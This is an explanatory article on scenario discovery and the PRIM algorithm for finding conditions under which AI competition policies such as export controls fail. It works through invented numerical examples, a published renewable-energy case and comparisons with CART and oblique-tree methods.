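# Scenario discovery for AI competition policies: finding the conditions under which a policy fails

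## What is scenario discovery, and why apply it to AI competition?

Scenario discovery is a method for finding the conditions under which a policy will fail. Analysts build a computer model, run it hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions, and search the results for simple combinations of assumptions associated with bad outcomes. They have used it on water supply, climate and defence. Hardly anyone has used it on competition between states over artificial intelligence, though the method suits the problem.

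A government whose companies lead in AI can, for example, use export controls to block sales of advanced chips to a rival, hoping to slow it down. If leads in AI tend to last, and even to grow, because the leading country earns and reinvests more, a delay of a year or two at the right moment could settle the contest. If rivals copy quickly, the leader gives up sales and goodwill for an advantage that will be gone in a few years anyway. And if the rival was racing mainly out of fear, the controls may convince it to race harder.

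Experts do not agree on which of these races is under way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often come to very different conclusions about timelines and risk. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.) RAND's own publications that year show similar disagreement. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models a series of strategic moves between the United States and China, much as game theorists once modelled nuclear rivalry. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes resilience and risk management the core of a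 competitive strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of either winning the race or slowing it. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also consider whether the worst danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives.

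This predicament is called deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, define it as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely future events are or which model best links actions to consequences. Many analysts also include disagreement about how to value the outcomes. An insurer pricing house fires faces only ordinary uncertainty because it can estimate how often houses burn from decades of claims, but there is no comparable record of AGI races.

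Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, so a policy tuned to any one date depends on that date being right. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken the year before. The same survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Changing how a question is framed can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. By early 2026, prediction markets pointed to the 2030s, and some heads of leading laboratories expected AGI within one to four years.

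### Three unknowns about the race

An AI competition policy is a state's approach to its rivals in AI, such as export controls, racing ahead or a negotiated slowdown. Three things matter most to whether such a policy works.

Lead persistence is how long an advantage in AI lasts before rivals catch up, if they ever do. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) describes two views of it. Economists of technological change tend to expect rivals to invest and imitate until they close the gap, and are unsure only how quickly. Others think AGI could let a leader make its advantage permanent. Sytsma points out that decisions about research spending, supply chains, controls on the spread of technology and international coordination may each rest on an unstated assumption about how long a lead will last. A government that assumes wrongly either overreacts to a temporary lead or ignores one that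 is about to become permanent.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities grow once AI contributes heavily to its own development. Sarma and colleagues describe a gradual view, in which each advance produces visible effects before the next one comes, and the path from human-level to far superhuman systems takes years. In the rapid view, AI that automates AI research compresses years of progress into months or weeks, possibly unseen outside the laboratory. A third view is that bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas will slow progress for a decade or more, even after research is fully automated. A negotiated slowdown needs time to reach agreement and something for inspectors to observe, both of which a gradual takeoff provides and a rapid one may lack.

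Rival intent is what the other state is trying to achieve in AI and how it would respond to restraint or pressure. A government that races because it fears its rival's lead may ease off when the rival does, while one that wants dominance will treat the same restraint as a chance to catch up. The two can look similar from outside, since both build data centres and profess peaceful aims. Unlike takeoff speed, intent is something the rival can conceal, and can change in response to the policy being considered.

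These unknowns interact, so they need to be studied together. A three-month lead presumably matters little if capabilities grow slowly over a decade, but it could matter a great deal if most of the growth happens within those three months. Three unknowns with ten possible values each make 1,000 combinations for every policy, and a serious model has many more than three inputs. Nobody can think through that many cases unaided, which is the practical reason to use a computer.

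### Robust Decision Making

Scenario discovery is one step in a larger procedure called Robust Decision Making (RDM). A robust policy does reasonably well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. Lempert and colleagues illustrate RDM with a water agency in Southern California, and every part of their example has a counterpart in AI competition.

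The work begins with framing, in which decision makers and other stakeholders list their goals, options and uncertainties, and define failure. For example, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency's 2005 plan was to meet growing demand for water by using 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, but it left out climate change. The agency decided that the plan would fail in any future where its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate.

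Next, analysts run the model. A run is one simulation of one policy with one set of input values. RAND simulated the 2005 plan under 200 sets of assumptions about climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. A run fails if its outcome is worse than the agreed threshold, and about 120 of the 200 runs failed.

The next step is scenario discovery itself, the search for what the failing runs have in common. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination: precipitation down by 10 percent or more, the share of it seeping into the aquifers down by 3 percent or more, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than planners expected. The plan became expensive when all three held, but should do tolerably well otherwise. An agency that tested one factor at a time could have missed the combination.

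The participants then weigh trade-offs and revise the plan. RAND tested an adaptive version that kept the same first steps but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and make changes if the gap grew too wide. This alone cut the failing runs from about 120 to about 30. Adding every available improvement at the outset removed nearly all of them but was the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose the adaptive plan with more recycling and more storage of surplus water, which left 25 failing runs. If anyone had still been unhappy, the process could have been repeated with the revised plan.

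Analysts can repeat the search for each candidate policy and compare the results in a vulnerability map, which shows the conditions under which each policy fails. In an invented example for AI competition, the map might show export controls failing wherever leads are short and the rival is frightened, and a negotiated slowdown failing wherever takeoff is fast and the rival wants dominance. A government with such a map would still have to choose a policy, but it would know which conditions would make that policy fail.

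The number of failing runs depends on the ranges the analysts chose for the inputs and on how they sampled from them, so it is not a probability of failure.

### Forecasts and hand-written scenarios

The usual way to use analysis in a decision is to forecast first and then choose. Lempert and colleagues call this "predict-then-act" and accept that it works when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. When they are not, the parties either argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or agree on a forecast and choose a policy that fails if the forecast is wrong.

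Their example of the damage is American terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed a federal guarantee to bring them back. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without the law, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND instead let that payment range from nothing to full compensation, and ran its model over thousands of combinations of 17 inputs. Whether the law saved money depended mostly on the chance of an attack with losses above $40 billion and on how much Congress would pay the uninsured. The law saved money at almost any level of compensation above zero. Congress renewed it. RAND believes its analysis contributed to the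 debate. That is its own assessment, but the error it found in the official estimates does not depend on it. The official analysts had no way to represent uncertainty about what a political body would do, so they used a single guess, and that guess determined the result. Analysis of AI policy is likely to make the same error with a rival's intent.

Forecasts can still help. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power and investment have real predictive value. In RDM, analysts use such evidence late, after they have found the conditions under which a policy fails, to estimate how likely those conditions are. This is a narrower problem than predicting when AGI will arrive, and sometimes an easier one.

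Planners who distrust forecasts often write scenarios instead, a handful of contrasting stories about the future. Scenarios help planners consider a wider range of futures without having to agree on how likely each one is. But someone has to pick three or four from a vast number of possible futures, and a reader who dislikes the conclusion can fairly object to the choice. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan for AI futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding, as defence planners do for a crisis over Taiwan, but this leaves open how to find the demanding ones. Scenario discovery selects the futures in which the policy under consideration fails.

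Games with human players are another option. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on one in which players act for four or more governments or technology companies in a race to advanced AI. Human players have an advantage over simulation because they can do things no modeller thought to program, but they cannot repeat the game ten thousand times.

### Where the method came from

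The idea grew out of an argument at RAND about war models. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics of the institute's expensive combat simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war, since everyone knew which forces each side had. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to give insight. The sceptics wondered how a model could give useful insight if nobody trusted its predictions.

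RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) distinguishes models that combine established knowledge to make predictions from exploratory models. Analysts use exploratory models to see what follows from many different sets of assumptions, without claiming that any one set is right. Bennett, Bankes and Brooks (1997) applied this approach to choosing a mix of weapons. Lempert's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes another early study, which compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. The team used a model with thirty uncertain inputs to generate 1,611 futures. All of them reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, yet their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Even fitting fifty years of data had not shown the modellers which future to expect.

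The search step came later, in 2007, when David Groves and Robert Lempert published a method for finding policy-relevant scenarios. Benjamin Bryant and Lempert developed it further in 2010. The usual algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), came from statistics. It trims thin slices off the range of assumptions until the policy fails in most of the remaining runs.

### Proposals and first attempts for AI

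Calls to use these methods on AI began around 2022. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, grew out of a conference talk in Berlin that year and is addressed to AI governance researchers. It proposes simulating governments, companies and the public as separate actors, each with its own rules of behaviour, and testing policies on tens of thousands of futures. Its two worked examples, on fairness and existential risk, are sketches for which no simulations were run. The series also goes too far in calling expected-utility reasoning (weighing outcomes by their probabilities) virtually useless under deep uncertainty, because RDM analysts often use probabilities. They try several sets of them and look for the point at which the preferred policy changes.

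Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, makes a broader argument about a period of rapid change in which experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised. Part of the concern is that experts who justify a policy with a prediction can lose people's trust if the prediction fails. Lempert recommends using several models, continuing to learn, and working out robust policies with the people affected. The paper is about human activity and its effects on the whole planet, but the point about trust also applies to AI, where a median forecast can move 13 years between one annual survey and the next.

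Few studies have applied scenario discovery to AI competition. In 2026, the proposal *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* still described the field as empty, as far as its author knew. Some simulation studies come close. *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, and *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) explored a race for autonomous weapons between two imaginary nations, which is narrower than the competition over AI as a whole. Sytsma's RAND model covers the wider competition, simulating two economies competing over AGI across thousands of combinations of inputs. It assumes that the systems they build can be reliably deployed.

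## How does PRIM find the conditions under which a policy fails?

The statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published the Patient Rule Induction Method in 1999 for what they called bump hunting, or finding the parts of a dataset where some quantity is unusually high. In scenario discovery the quantity is 1 for a failing run and 0 for any other, so a bump is a region of the inputs where failures are concentrated. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, lists the changes needed for this use. Most of them help a person compare candidate regions, for instance by showing what share of all the failures each one contains. RAND's *sdtoolkit-package* (2011), the documentation for Bryant's software, calls the result a "coverage-oriented version" of the original.

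Suppose a government is considering export controls, and its analysts have a model of the AI race with ten inputs. One input is how long a lead in AI lasts, which ranges from 0 to 6 years. Another is the length of takeoff, here the time from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human ability, which ranges from 0 to 4 years. A third is the rival's hostility, scored from 0 to 1. The other seven are things like the price of electricity. This example is invented, and its numbers have no bearing on real export controls.

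### Sampling and labelling the runs

The analysts can do 1,000 runs and have to choose the input values for each. Random draws would work but leave clumps and gaps, so the usual choice is a Latin hypercube. The computer divides each input's range into 1,000 equal intervals, uses every interval exactly once, and pairs the intervals of different inputs at random. The runs then include 1,000 evenly spread lead lengths, 1,000 evenly spread takeoff times, and so on, but not every combination of them.

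*Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) explains that under deep uncertainty, analysts typically treat every value in a range as equally likely. They do this to search the whole range evenly, and they don't have to believe that the values really are equally likely.

The analysts next label each run as a success or a failure. They might agree that export controls fail if the country ends up with a smaller lead than it would have had without them. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 runs fail, a base rate of 0.20. A run that barely misses the threshold gets the same label as one that misses it by a wide margin, so it helps to try more than one threshold. RAND's package includes a function for doing so.

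### Peeling

A box is a set of lower or upper limits on some of the inputs. PRIM starts with a box that has no limits, so it holds all 1,000 runs. For each of the ten inputs, PRIM considers two slices, the 5 percent of runs with the lowest values and the 5 percent with the highest. This gives 20 slices of 50 runs each. PRIM removes the slice that leaves the highest share of failures among the runs still in the box.

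Suppose the 50 runs with the longest leads include no failures. Removing them leaves 200 failures among 950 runs, which raises the share of failures from 0.200 to 0.211. Electricity price makes no difference in this model, so 50 runs from one end of its range would include about ten failures, and removing them would leave the share about the same. PRIM therefore removes the runs with the longest leads, which puts an upper limit on lead persistence, and repeats the process on the remaining 950 runs.

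Each step gains very little, and there are many steps. If α is the peeling fraction (here 0.05), the share of runs left after L peels is (1 − α)^L, a relation that appears in the formal statement of PRIM in *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014). To get from 1,000 runs to 250, the share left has to fall to 0.25:

0.95^L = 0.25, so L = ln 0.25 / ln 0.95 ≈ 27

Suppose that those 27 peels all fall on lead persistence and takeoff speed, 13 or 14 on each. That is enough to halve both ranges. The box now reads "lead under 3 years and takeoff under 2 years", or "short lead and fast takeoff", and its 250 runs include 150 of the 200 failures. Another 11 peels or so, all on hostility, add the limit "hostility above 0.44" and leave 140 runs with 119 failures. (In a real search the peels would jump back and forth between inputs.)

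PRIM stops when the box contains too few runs to keep trimming. The default minimum in EMA Workbench, a widely used free package, is 5 percent of all runs, according to its *prim* documentation. If each step removes 5 percent of the remaining runs, PRIM reaches that minimum in about 58 steps and gives the analyst a path of nearly 60 boxes, each inside the one before.

### Coverage, density and support

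Three ratios describe any box on the path:

- Coverage = failing runs in the box / all failing runs
- Density = failing runs in the box / all runs in the box
- Support = all runs in the box / all runs

Readers who know machine learning will recognise coverage as recall and density as precision. Some software calls support "mass".

| | Short lead, fast takeoff | Short lead, fast takeoff, hostile rival |
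|---|---|---|
| Runs in the box | 250 | 140 |
| Failing runs in the box | 150 | 119 |
| Support | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Density | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Coverage | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Failing runs the box misses | 50 | 81 |
| Runs in the box that do not fail | 100 | 21 |

Density is useful only when compared with the base rate. If 55 percent of all runs failed, a box with a density of 0.60 would be of little use. Here the base rate is 0.20, so failures are three times as common in the first box as in the runs overall, and 4.25 times as common in the second. Dividing coverage by support gives the same two ratios, which helps in checking published results, since they do not always include all four figures.

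Bryant and Lempert also wanted boxes to be interpretable, meaning that a decision maker can understand and use them. Interpretability has no agreed formula, but analysts usually count the boxes and the inputs that each one limits. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) cites the scenario planner Peter Schwartz's advice to stop at three or four regions, each with limits on two or three uncertainties.

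### Why the slices are thin

Why not cut faster? Removing half the runs at a time would reach 250 runs in two cuts instead of 27.

One problem with large cuts is that they can overshoot. Suppose that export controls fail whenever the lead is under four years and takeoff is fast. A cut that halves the range of leads lowers the limit to three years and excludes a quarter of the failing region. Thin peels lower the limit by about 0.2 years at a time, so they can miss the four-year mark by only about that much.

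Interactions between inputs are a bigger problem. If fast takeoff causes failures only when leads are short, takeoff will not look very important across all 1,000 runs, because the runs with long leads dilute its effect. A method that makes large cuts may discard most of the runs through cuts on other inputs before the effect becomes visible. PRIM removes thin slices, so a few peels on lead persistence reveal the effect while plenty of runs remain. The "patient" in the method's name refers to these small cuts. A greedy search instead takes the largest gain available at every step.

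But peeling thin slices requires many runs, because PRIM compares slices by their share of failures, and a slice with few runs gives a noisy estimate of that share. Arzamasov calculates the size of the error. With N runs in total, a slice holds n = α(1 − α)^j × N runs after j peels, and if the true share of failures there is μ, the estimate has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/n. In the example, the first slices hold 50 runs, and a true share of 0.20 comes with a standard error of about 0.06. After 27 peels, a slice holds 12 or 13 runs, and a true share of 0.30 comes with a standard error of 0.13. By then PRIM can easily trim the wrong input by chance. An analyst with only 200 runs would be comparing slices of ten from the first step, which is a good reason to use thicker slices or, better, to do more runs.

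### Which slice is best?

When all inputs are continuous, every candidate slice holds about the same number of runs, so it makes sense to remove the one that raises density most. The rule goes wrong when some inputs are categorical.

Suppose the analysts had recorded the rival's intent as a label, hostile or not, instead of a score. PRIM would then have to remove a whole category or leave it alone, because it cannot trim 5 percent off a label. In the box with 250 runs and 150 failures, suppose the rival is not hostile in 110 runs, 31 of which fail. Removing all 110 raises density from 0.60 to 0.85. Removing a thin slice of 12 runs with no failures would raise it only to 0.63. The standard rule therefore makes the larger cut, although that cut removes 31 failures from the box.

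Friedman and Fisher had seen this coming and suggested two more lenient rules. Let n and d be the number of runs and the density of the current box, and n′ and d′ the same for the box that remains after a cut. The three rules, or objective functions, each pick the cut with the highest value of a different quantity:

- Standard: d′
- First lenient rule: (d′ − d) / (n − n′)
- Second lenient rule: n′ × (d′ − d) / (n − n′)

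The first lenient rule measures the gain in density per run removed. This is 0.25/110, or 0.0023, for the label and 0.030/12, or 0.0025, for the thin slice, so the thin slice scores slightly higher. Under the second rule it scores much higher, 0.60 to 0.32. The second formula simplifies to the density of the current box minus the density of the slice, so the slice's size doesn't affect the score and PRIM removes whichever slice has the lowest density of failures.

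Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, tested the rules on data from earlier studies. Where all the inputs were continuous, the standard rule and the first lenient rule gave almost identical paths. The third case was a model of European emissions trading with 46 uncertain inputs, some continuous, some whole numbers and some categories. Across 20,000 runs, both lenient rules found boxes with better coverage and density than the standard rule. They recommend a lenient rule as the default, and EMA Workbench uses the first one. A lenient rule is probably also the better choice for modelling an AI race, since a rival's aims are easier to describe with a category than with a number.

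### Pasting and the second box

After peeling, PRIM does the reverse, called pasting: it adds thin slices back along the edges of a box and keeps them as long as density does not fall. This is meant to loosen limits that early peels set too tightly. For example, PRIM might have trimmed some moderately fast takeoffs while the box still included long leads. Once the long leads are gone, those same takeoffs may turn out to contain many failures. In practice, pasting seems to matter little. Bach (2024), in *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions*, notes that people often leave it out, and Arzamasov found in experiments that doing so made no significant difference.

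One box rarely catches every failure, and the remaining failures may have a different cause. Once the analyst has chosen a box, PRIM sets aside the runs inside it and searches the rest, a step statisticians call covering. If the analyst picks "short lead and fast takeoff", 750 runs remain, 50 of them failures, so the second search starts from a base rate of 0.067. PRIM will find a second box if many of those 50 share conditions, such as a long lead and an extremely hostile rival, but it will find nothing worth reporting if they are scattered.

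EMA Workbench also offers a variant that keeps all the runs but relabels the failures in the first box as non-failures, which lowers the density of a second box that overlaps the first.

### Why a person picks the box

PRIM produces a sequence of boxes, and the analyst chooses one. The densest box is often tiny and defined by many conditions, which is why the computer isn't simply programmed to take the last box or the densest.

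Two scores that combine coverage and density are in common use, and they rank the two boxes in the invented example differently. The F-score, the harmonic mean of coverage and density, is 0.67 for the wide box, "short lead and fast takeoff", and 0.70 for the narrow one, which adds a hostile rival. Weighted relative accuracy, which Bach describes as a popular measure of quality for this kind of search, is support × (density − base rate). It is 0.100 for the wide box and 0.091 for the narrow one. Neither score accounts for how many conditions the reader has to keep in mind. Bryant concluded that coverage, density and interpretability are generally in tension and that no all-purpose objective exists. The software therefore plots coverage against density for the whole path, and the analyst looks for a point where a small gain in one starts to require a large loss in the other.

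Which box is better depends on what the government means to do with it. If the government has an easy fallback, such as talks it could open at short notice, it should choose the wide box, because the 100 false alarms do little harm and the box misses only 50 failures. The narrow box is better if giving up export controls would be harmful and hard to reverse, since it raises only 21 false alarms. But the government may never learn how hostile its rival is, and a box that depends on knowing this may be less useful to it, despite its density of 0.85.

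PRIM leaves several choices to the analyst. In Uncertain Futures, an online guide to such methods, the user selects a box before pasting and again before covering, then judges how relevant each limit is. An analyst who dislikes export controls could abuse this discretion by picking whichever box looks most alarming. Publishing the path makes such abuse easy to spot, because critics can see the boxes the analyst passed over.

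### Two checks on the limits

PRIM always returns some set of conditions, whether or not they affect the policy's failure. With seven irrelevant inputs and dozens of peels, it is likely to limit at least one of those inputs by accident. Bryant's software includes two checks for this, and other packages include copies of them.

The first is the quasi-p-value. To test a limit, the software drops it and counts the runs and failures in the larger box. If the limit is irrelevant, the runs in the smaller box should resemble a random draw from the larger one. The quasi-p-value is the probability that such a draw would contain at least as many failures as the smaller box. *Source code for emat.workbench.analysis.prim*, from TMIP-EMAT, a version of the software for transport planners, describes it as a one-sided binomial test.

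Without the limit on hostility, the box has 250 runs and a density of 0.60, so a random draw of 140 runs should contain about 84 failures, give or take six. The narrow box, which has 140 runs, contains 119 failures. The chance of drawing at least that many is roughly one in ten billion, so the limit stays. Suppose PRIM had also limited the price of electricity, and that dropping this limit would widen the box from 140 runs and 119 failures to 150 runs and 126 failures. The wider box has a density of 0.84, so a random draw of 140 runs should contain about 118 failures, and the chance of getting 119 or more is about 0.4. The analyst should drop the limit on price, because the simpler box has almost the same density.

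The p-value is called "quasi" because the assumptions behind the calculation are, according to sdtoolkit's documentation, "likely not actually met". PRIM has already searched through 20 slices at every step for the ones that raise density, so even a limit that arose by luck will look better than a random draw. A high quasi-p-value is a good reason to drop a limit, but a middling one, such as 0.03, is weak evidence for keeping it.

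The second check is to repeat the search on part of the data. In the TMIP-EMAT code, the computer picks half the runs at random, runs PRIM on them, and finds the box on the new path whose coverage is closest to that of the original box. It records which inputs this box limits, then does the same for the box with the closest density. After ten rounds, the analyst has a count for every input. In the example, lead persistence and takeoff speed might be limited in all ten rounds, hostility in nine and the price of electricity in two. An input whose appearance depends on which runs were picked does not belong in a scenario that a government will plan around. However, each half has only 500 runs and about 100 failures, so the search can also miss an input with a real but modest effect.

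Both checks test whether a box describes the runs. They cannot reveal whether the model that produced the runs is any good.

### A real case: renewable energy in the United States

In their 2010 article, *Thinking Inside the Box*, Bryant and Lempert tested a proposal that the United States should get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They looked for the conditions under which the economic cost would be unacceptably high. They varied nine inputs to an existing simulation model, using a Latin hypercube. The ranges, listed by Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, include 450 to 1,000 million tons for the supply of cheap biomass (plant material for fuel), 80 to 100 gallons per ton for the yield of biofuel, and $90 to $200 per ton for the backstop price of biomass.

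Bryant later shared the data, and the EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis. Its figures differ slightly from the article's because the two programs break ties and score slices differently, but the conclusions are the same. The cost was too high in 89 of the 882 runs, a base rate of 0.10.

With 10 percent peels, the path ends at a box in which every run fails, but that box limits six inputs and contains only half of the failures. Following Bryant and Lempert, the tutorial goes back along the path to a box with four limits. That box contains 87 runs, 67 of them failures, for a density of 0.77 and a coverage of 0.75. Failures are more than seven times as common there as in the runs overall.

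The box shows that renewables become too expensive when cheap biomass is scarce (under about 756 million tons), the backstop price is high (above about $150 per ton), drivers hardly cut back on fuel as its price rises (a demand elasticity between −0.42 and −0.20), and biofuel from plant fibre costs more than about $73 per unit to make.

The two checks can disagree, as they do on the last of these limits, the one on production cost. In the resampling test, production cost turned up nine times out of ten, which seems to support keeping it, and the other three inputs turned up every time. But its quasi-p-value was 0.16, against less than 0.00001 for each of the others, and the tutorial drops it. The box then grows from 87 to 95 runs and includes one more failure, so density falls by 0.05 to 0.72 and coverage rises slightly to 0.76. Only one of the eight added runs fails, so the limit may well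 have been helping to separate failures from successes, but eight runs are too few to tell. Most people who have to explain the result to a minister would probably accept the lower density to have three conditions instead of four.

That left 787 runs, 21 of them failures. The tutorial ran PRIM on these to find a second box with a density of at least 0.8, but the best box reached only 0.35. (The tutorial's text calls this figure coverage, but the software applies the threshold to density.) So nearly a quarter of the expensive futures fall outside the one scenario that PRIM found in Bryant and Lempert's data.

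## Which other methods do the same job, and where does PRIM go wrong?

PRIM found one useful box in Bryant and Lempert's data and left 21 failures unexplained. Those failures may have nothing in common, but PRIM can also miss a pattern because of the way it searches. Researchers have built other methods to deal with that.

The main alternative is Classification and Regression Trees (CART), which Leo Breiman and other statisticians published in 1984. PRIM trims a single box. CART splits all the runs in two, then splits each part in two again, and so on. At every step it tries each input and each possible cut-off, and makes the split that leaves the two sides least mixed. The usual measure of mixture is Gini impurity:

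Gini impurity = 1 − the sum of the squared shares of each outcome

In the invented example of export controls, 200 of the 1,000 runs fail, so the impurity is 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32. Suppose a split at a lead of three years puts 170 failures among the 500 runs with shorter leads and 30 among the 500 with longer ones. The two sides have impurities of 0.45 and 0.11, which average 0.28. If no other split gives a lower average, CART makes this one and then repeats the search within each half. In the short-lead half, the next split might be at a takeoff of two years, which separates 250 runs with 150 failures from 250 runs with 20. In the long-lead half, it might be on hostility.

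CART stops splitting when a split would leave too few runs on one side. The default minimum in EMA Workbench's *cart* is 5 percent of all runs, the same as for PRIM. The regions where the policy fails in most runs make up the scenario.

CART puts every run in exactly one region, so the analyst can see where the policy works as well as where it fails. It also doesn't need anyone to pick a box, and it can handle more than two outcomes.

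CART's drawback is that it is greedy and never revises a split. An early split can cut through a failing region, which CART must then describe in pieces. CART also uses up the data quickly. Halving 1,000 runs four times leaves about 62 in each part, and a fifth halving would go below the minimum of 50. PRIM can take nearly 60 small steps with the same data. When Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen applied CART to 286 runs of a model of the world economy, they got 15 regions, and one of the two purest held just 16 runs. Arzamasov adds that CART's regions can change a lot from one set of runs to the next.

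Getting only one box can also be a disadvantage. Arzamasov and Böhm (2021), in *REDS*, make this point about Best Interval, an algorithm that returns the box with the highest weighted relative accuracy. In a version of their example adapted to a race, a policy always fails if the lead lasts less than a year, fails less often as the lead grows from one year to two, and never fails beyond that. If the analysts let leads range up to 2.5 years, the best box is "under 1.4 years". If they let leads range up to 6 years, it becomes "under 1.75 years", even though the policy is the same. PRIM's path would show the analysts the changes at one year and at two, whatever the range.

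An early comparison of CART and PRIM at RAND, which Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen summarise, found neither method superior. CART produced too many boxes, while PRIM tended to put limits on too many inputs and could enclose two unrelated failing regions in one box.

### When failures lie along a diagonal

Both methods put limits on one input at a time, which is a problem when failure depends on how two inputs compare. Suppose a government plans to race ahead and then use its lead to make its AI systems safe before rivals catch up. The plan fails if the safety work takes longer than the lead lasts. If both times range evenly and independently from 0 to 6 years, half of all runs fail. The boundary between failure and success is a diagonal line on a chart of one time against the other.

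No box fits this well. A box with no false alarms misses half the failures, and widening it to catch more of them brings in successes:

| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Lead under 3 years, safety work over 3 years | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Lead under 4 years, safety work over 2 years | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Lead under 5 years, safety work over 1 year | 0.94 | 0.68 |

The first box leaves out a race with a one-year lead and two years of safety work, even though the plan fails in that race. Adding boxes raises coverage slowly, since without false alarms three boxes can cover 75 percent of the failures and seven can cover 87.5 percent. A reader shown seven boxes may also not notice that they all follow from one short rule.

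The easiest fix is to add a column to PRIM's data for the safety time minus the lead. PRIM then needs only one limit, at zero, and misclassifies no cases. But the analyst has to suspect that the boundary is diagonal before knowing to add this column.

*Improving scenario discovery using orthogonal rotations* (Dalal, Han and colleagues, 2013) introduced PCA-PRIM, which finds such combinations automatically. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the failing runs are most and least spread out, rotates the inputs to match those directions, and runs PRIM on the rotated inputs. In the race example, the failing runs form a triangle, and the two directions are the sum of the two times and their difference, which is the input PRIM needs. *Thinking Outside the Box* (ter Horst, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft, reports that PCA-PRIM raised the F-score by 37 percent on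 artificial data and by 16 percent on a policy model.

PCA-PRIM uses one rotation for the whole dataset, so it struggles when the boundary runs at different angles in different places, as it often does in real models. That could easily happen in a race. If a hostile rival's sabotage doubled the time needed for safety work, the boundary would have one slope for hostile rivals and another for the rest. Rotation also works badly with categories, because a label such as "hostile" can't be added to or subtracted from a number of years. The rules can also be hard to explain. A minister can follow "the safety work takes longer than the lead", but probably not "0.6 times the lead minus 0.4 times the chip price plus 1.2 times the length of takeoff is below 2.5".

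Logistic regression, which estimates the probability of failure from a weighted sum of the inputs, can also draw a tilted boundary. Reed Group's *Intro to Scenario Discovery*, a set of training exercises, includes it. Ter Horst and colleagues think the benefits and drawbacks of logistic regression compared with PRIM are still unclear.

### Oblique trees and the 2026 benchmark

Oblique decision trees work like CART, except that each split can be a tilted line that combines several inputs. Since each split can have its own angle, these trees should in theory fit boundaries that a method using a single rotation can't fit.

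ter Horst and colleagues tested this in 2026 as part of a new benchmark for scenario discovery. Earlier comparisons had mostly used test cases that their makers designed for the occasion, which made the results hard to compare. The benchmark has eight standard shapes that stand for failing regions. Five are flat (a tilted rectangle, a barbell, a radial segment, a sine wave and a star), and three are solid (a barbell, a radial segment and a saddle). Each has tilted edges, edges at several angles, curved edges or some mixture of these. The analyst can blur the edges by relabelling some points outside the shape as failures, with a probability that falls off exponentially with distance. It is also possible to add irrelevant inputs, up to a total of 30. The measures are coverage, density, running time and stand-ins for interpretability, such as the number of regions.

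They chose HHCART(D), which performed best of the six oblique trees ter Horst had screened for the thesis. At each split, it finds the main direction of spread among the failures and among the successes, uses these directions to construct a few tilted splits, and compares the best of them with the best ordinary split. They compared HHCART(D) with PRIM and CART on the tilted rectangle and the flat barbell, with 10,000 points each and moderately blurred edges. The F-scores below are calculated from the published coverage and density.

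| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

They concluded that HHCART(D) did not outperform the older methods. That is a little harsh if only coverage and density count, since HHCART(D)'s F-score is at least as high as the others' on both shapes. The conclusion depends on how hard its rules are to read. HHCART(D) needed four tilted inequalities to describe the barbell, and a deeper tree that balanced coverage and density at 0.83 each needed three regions and seven inequalities.

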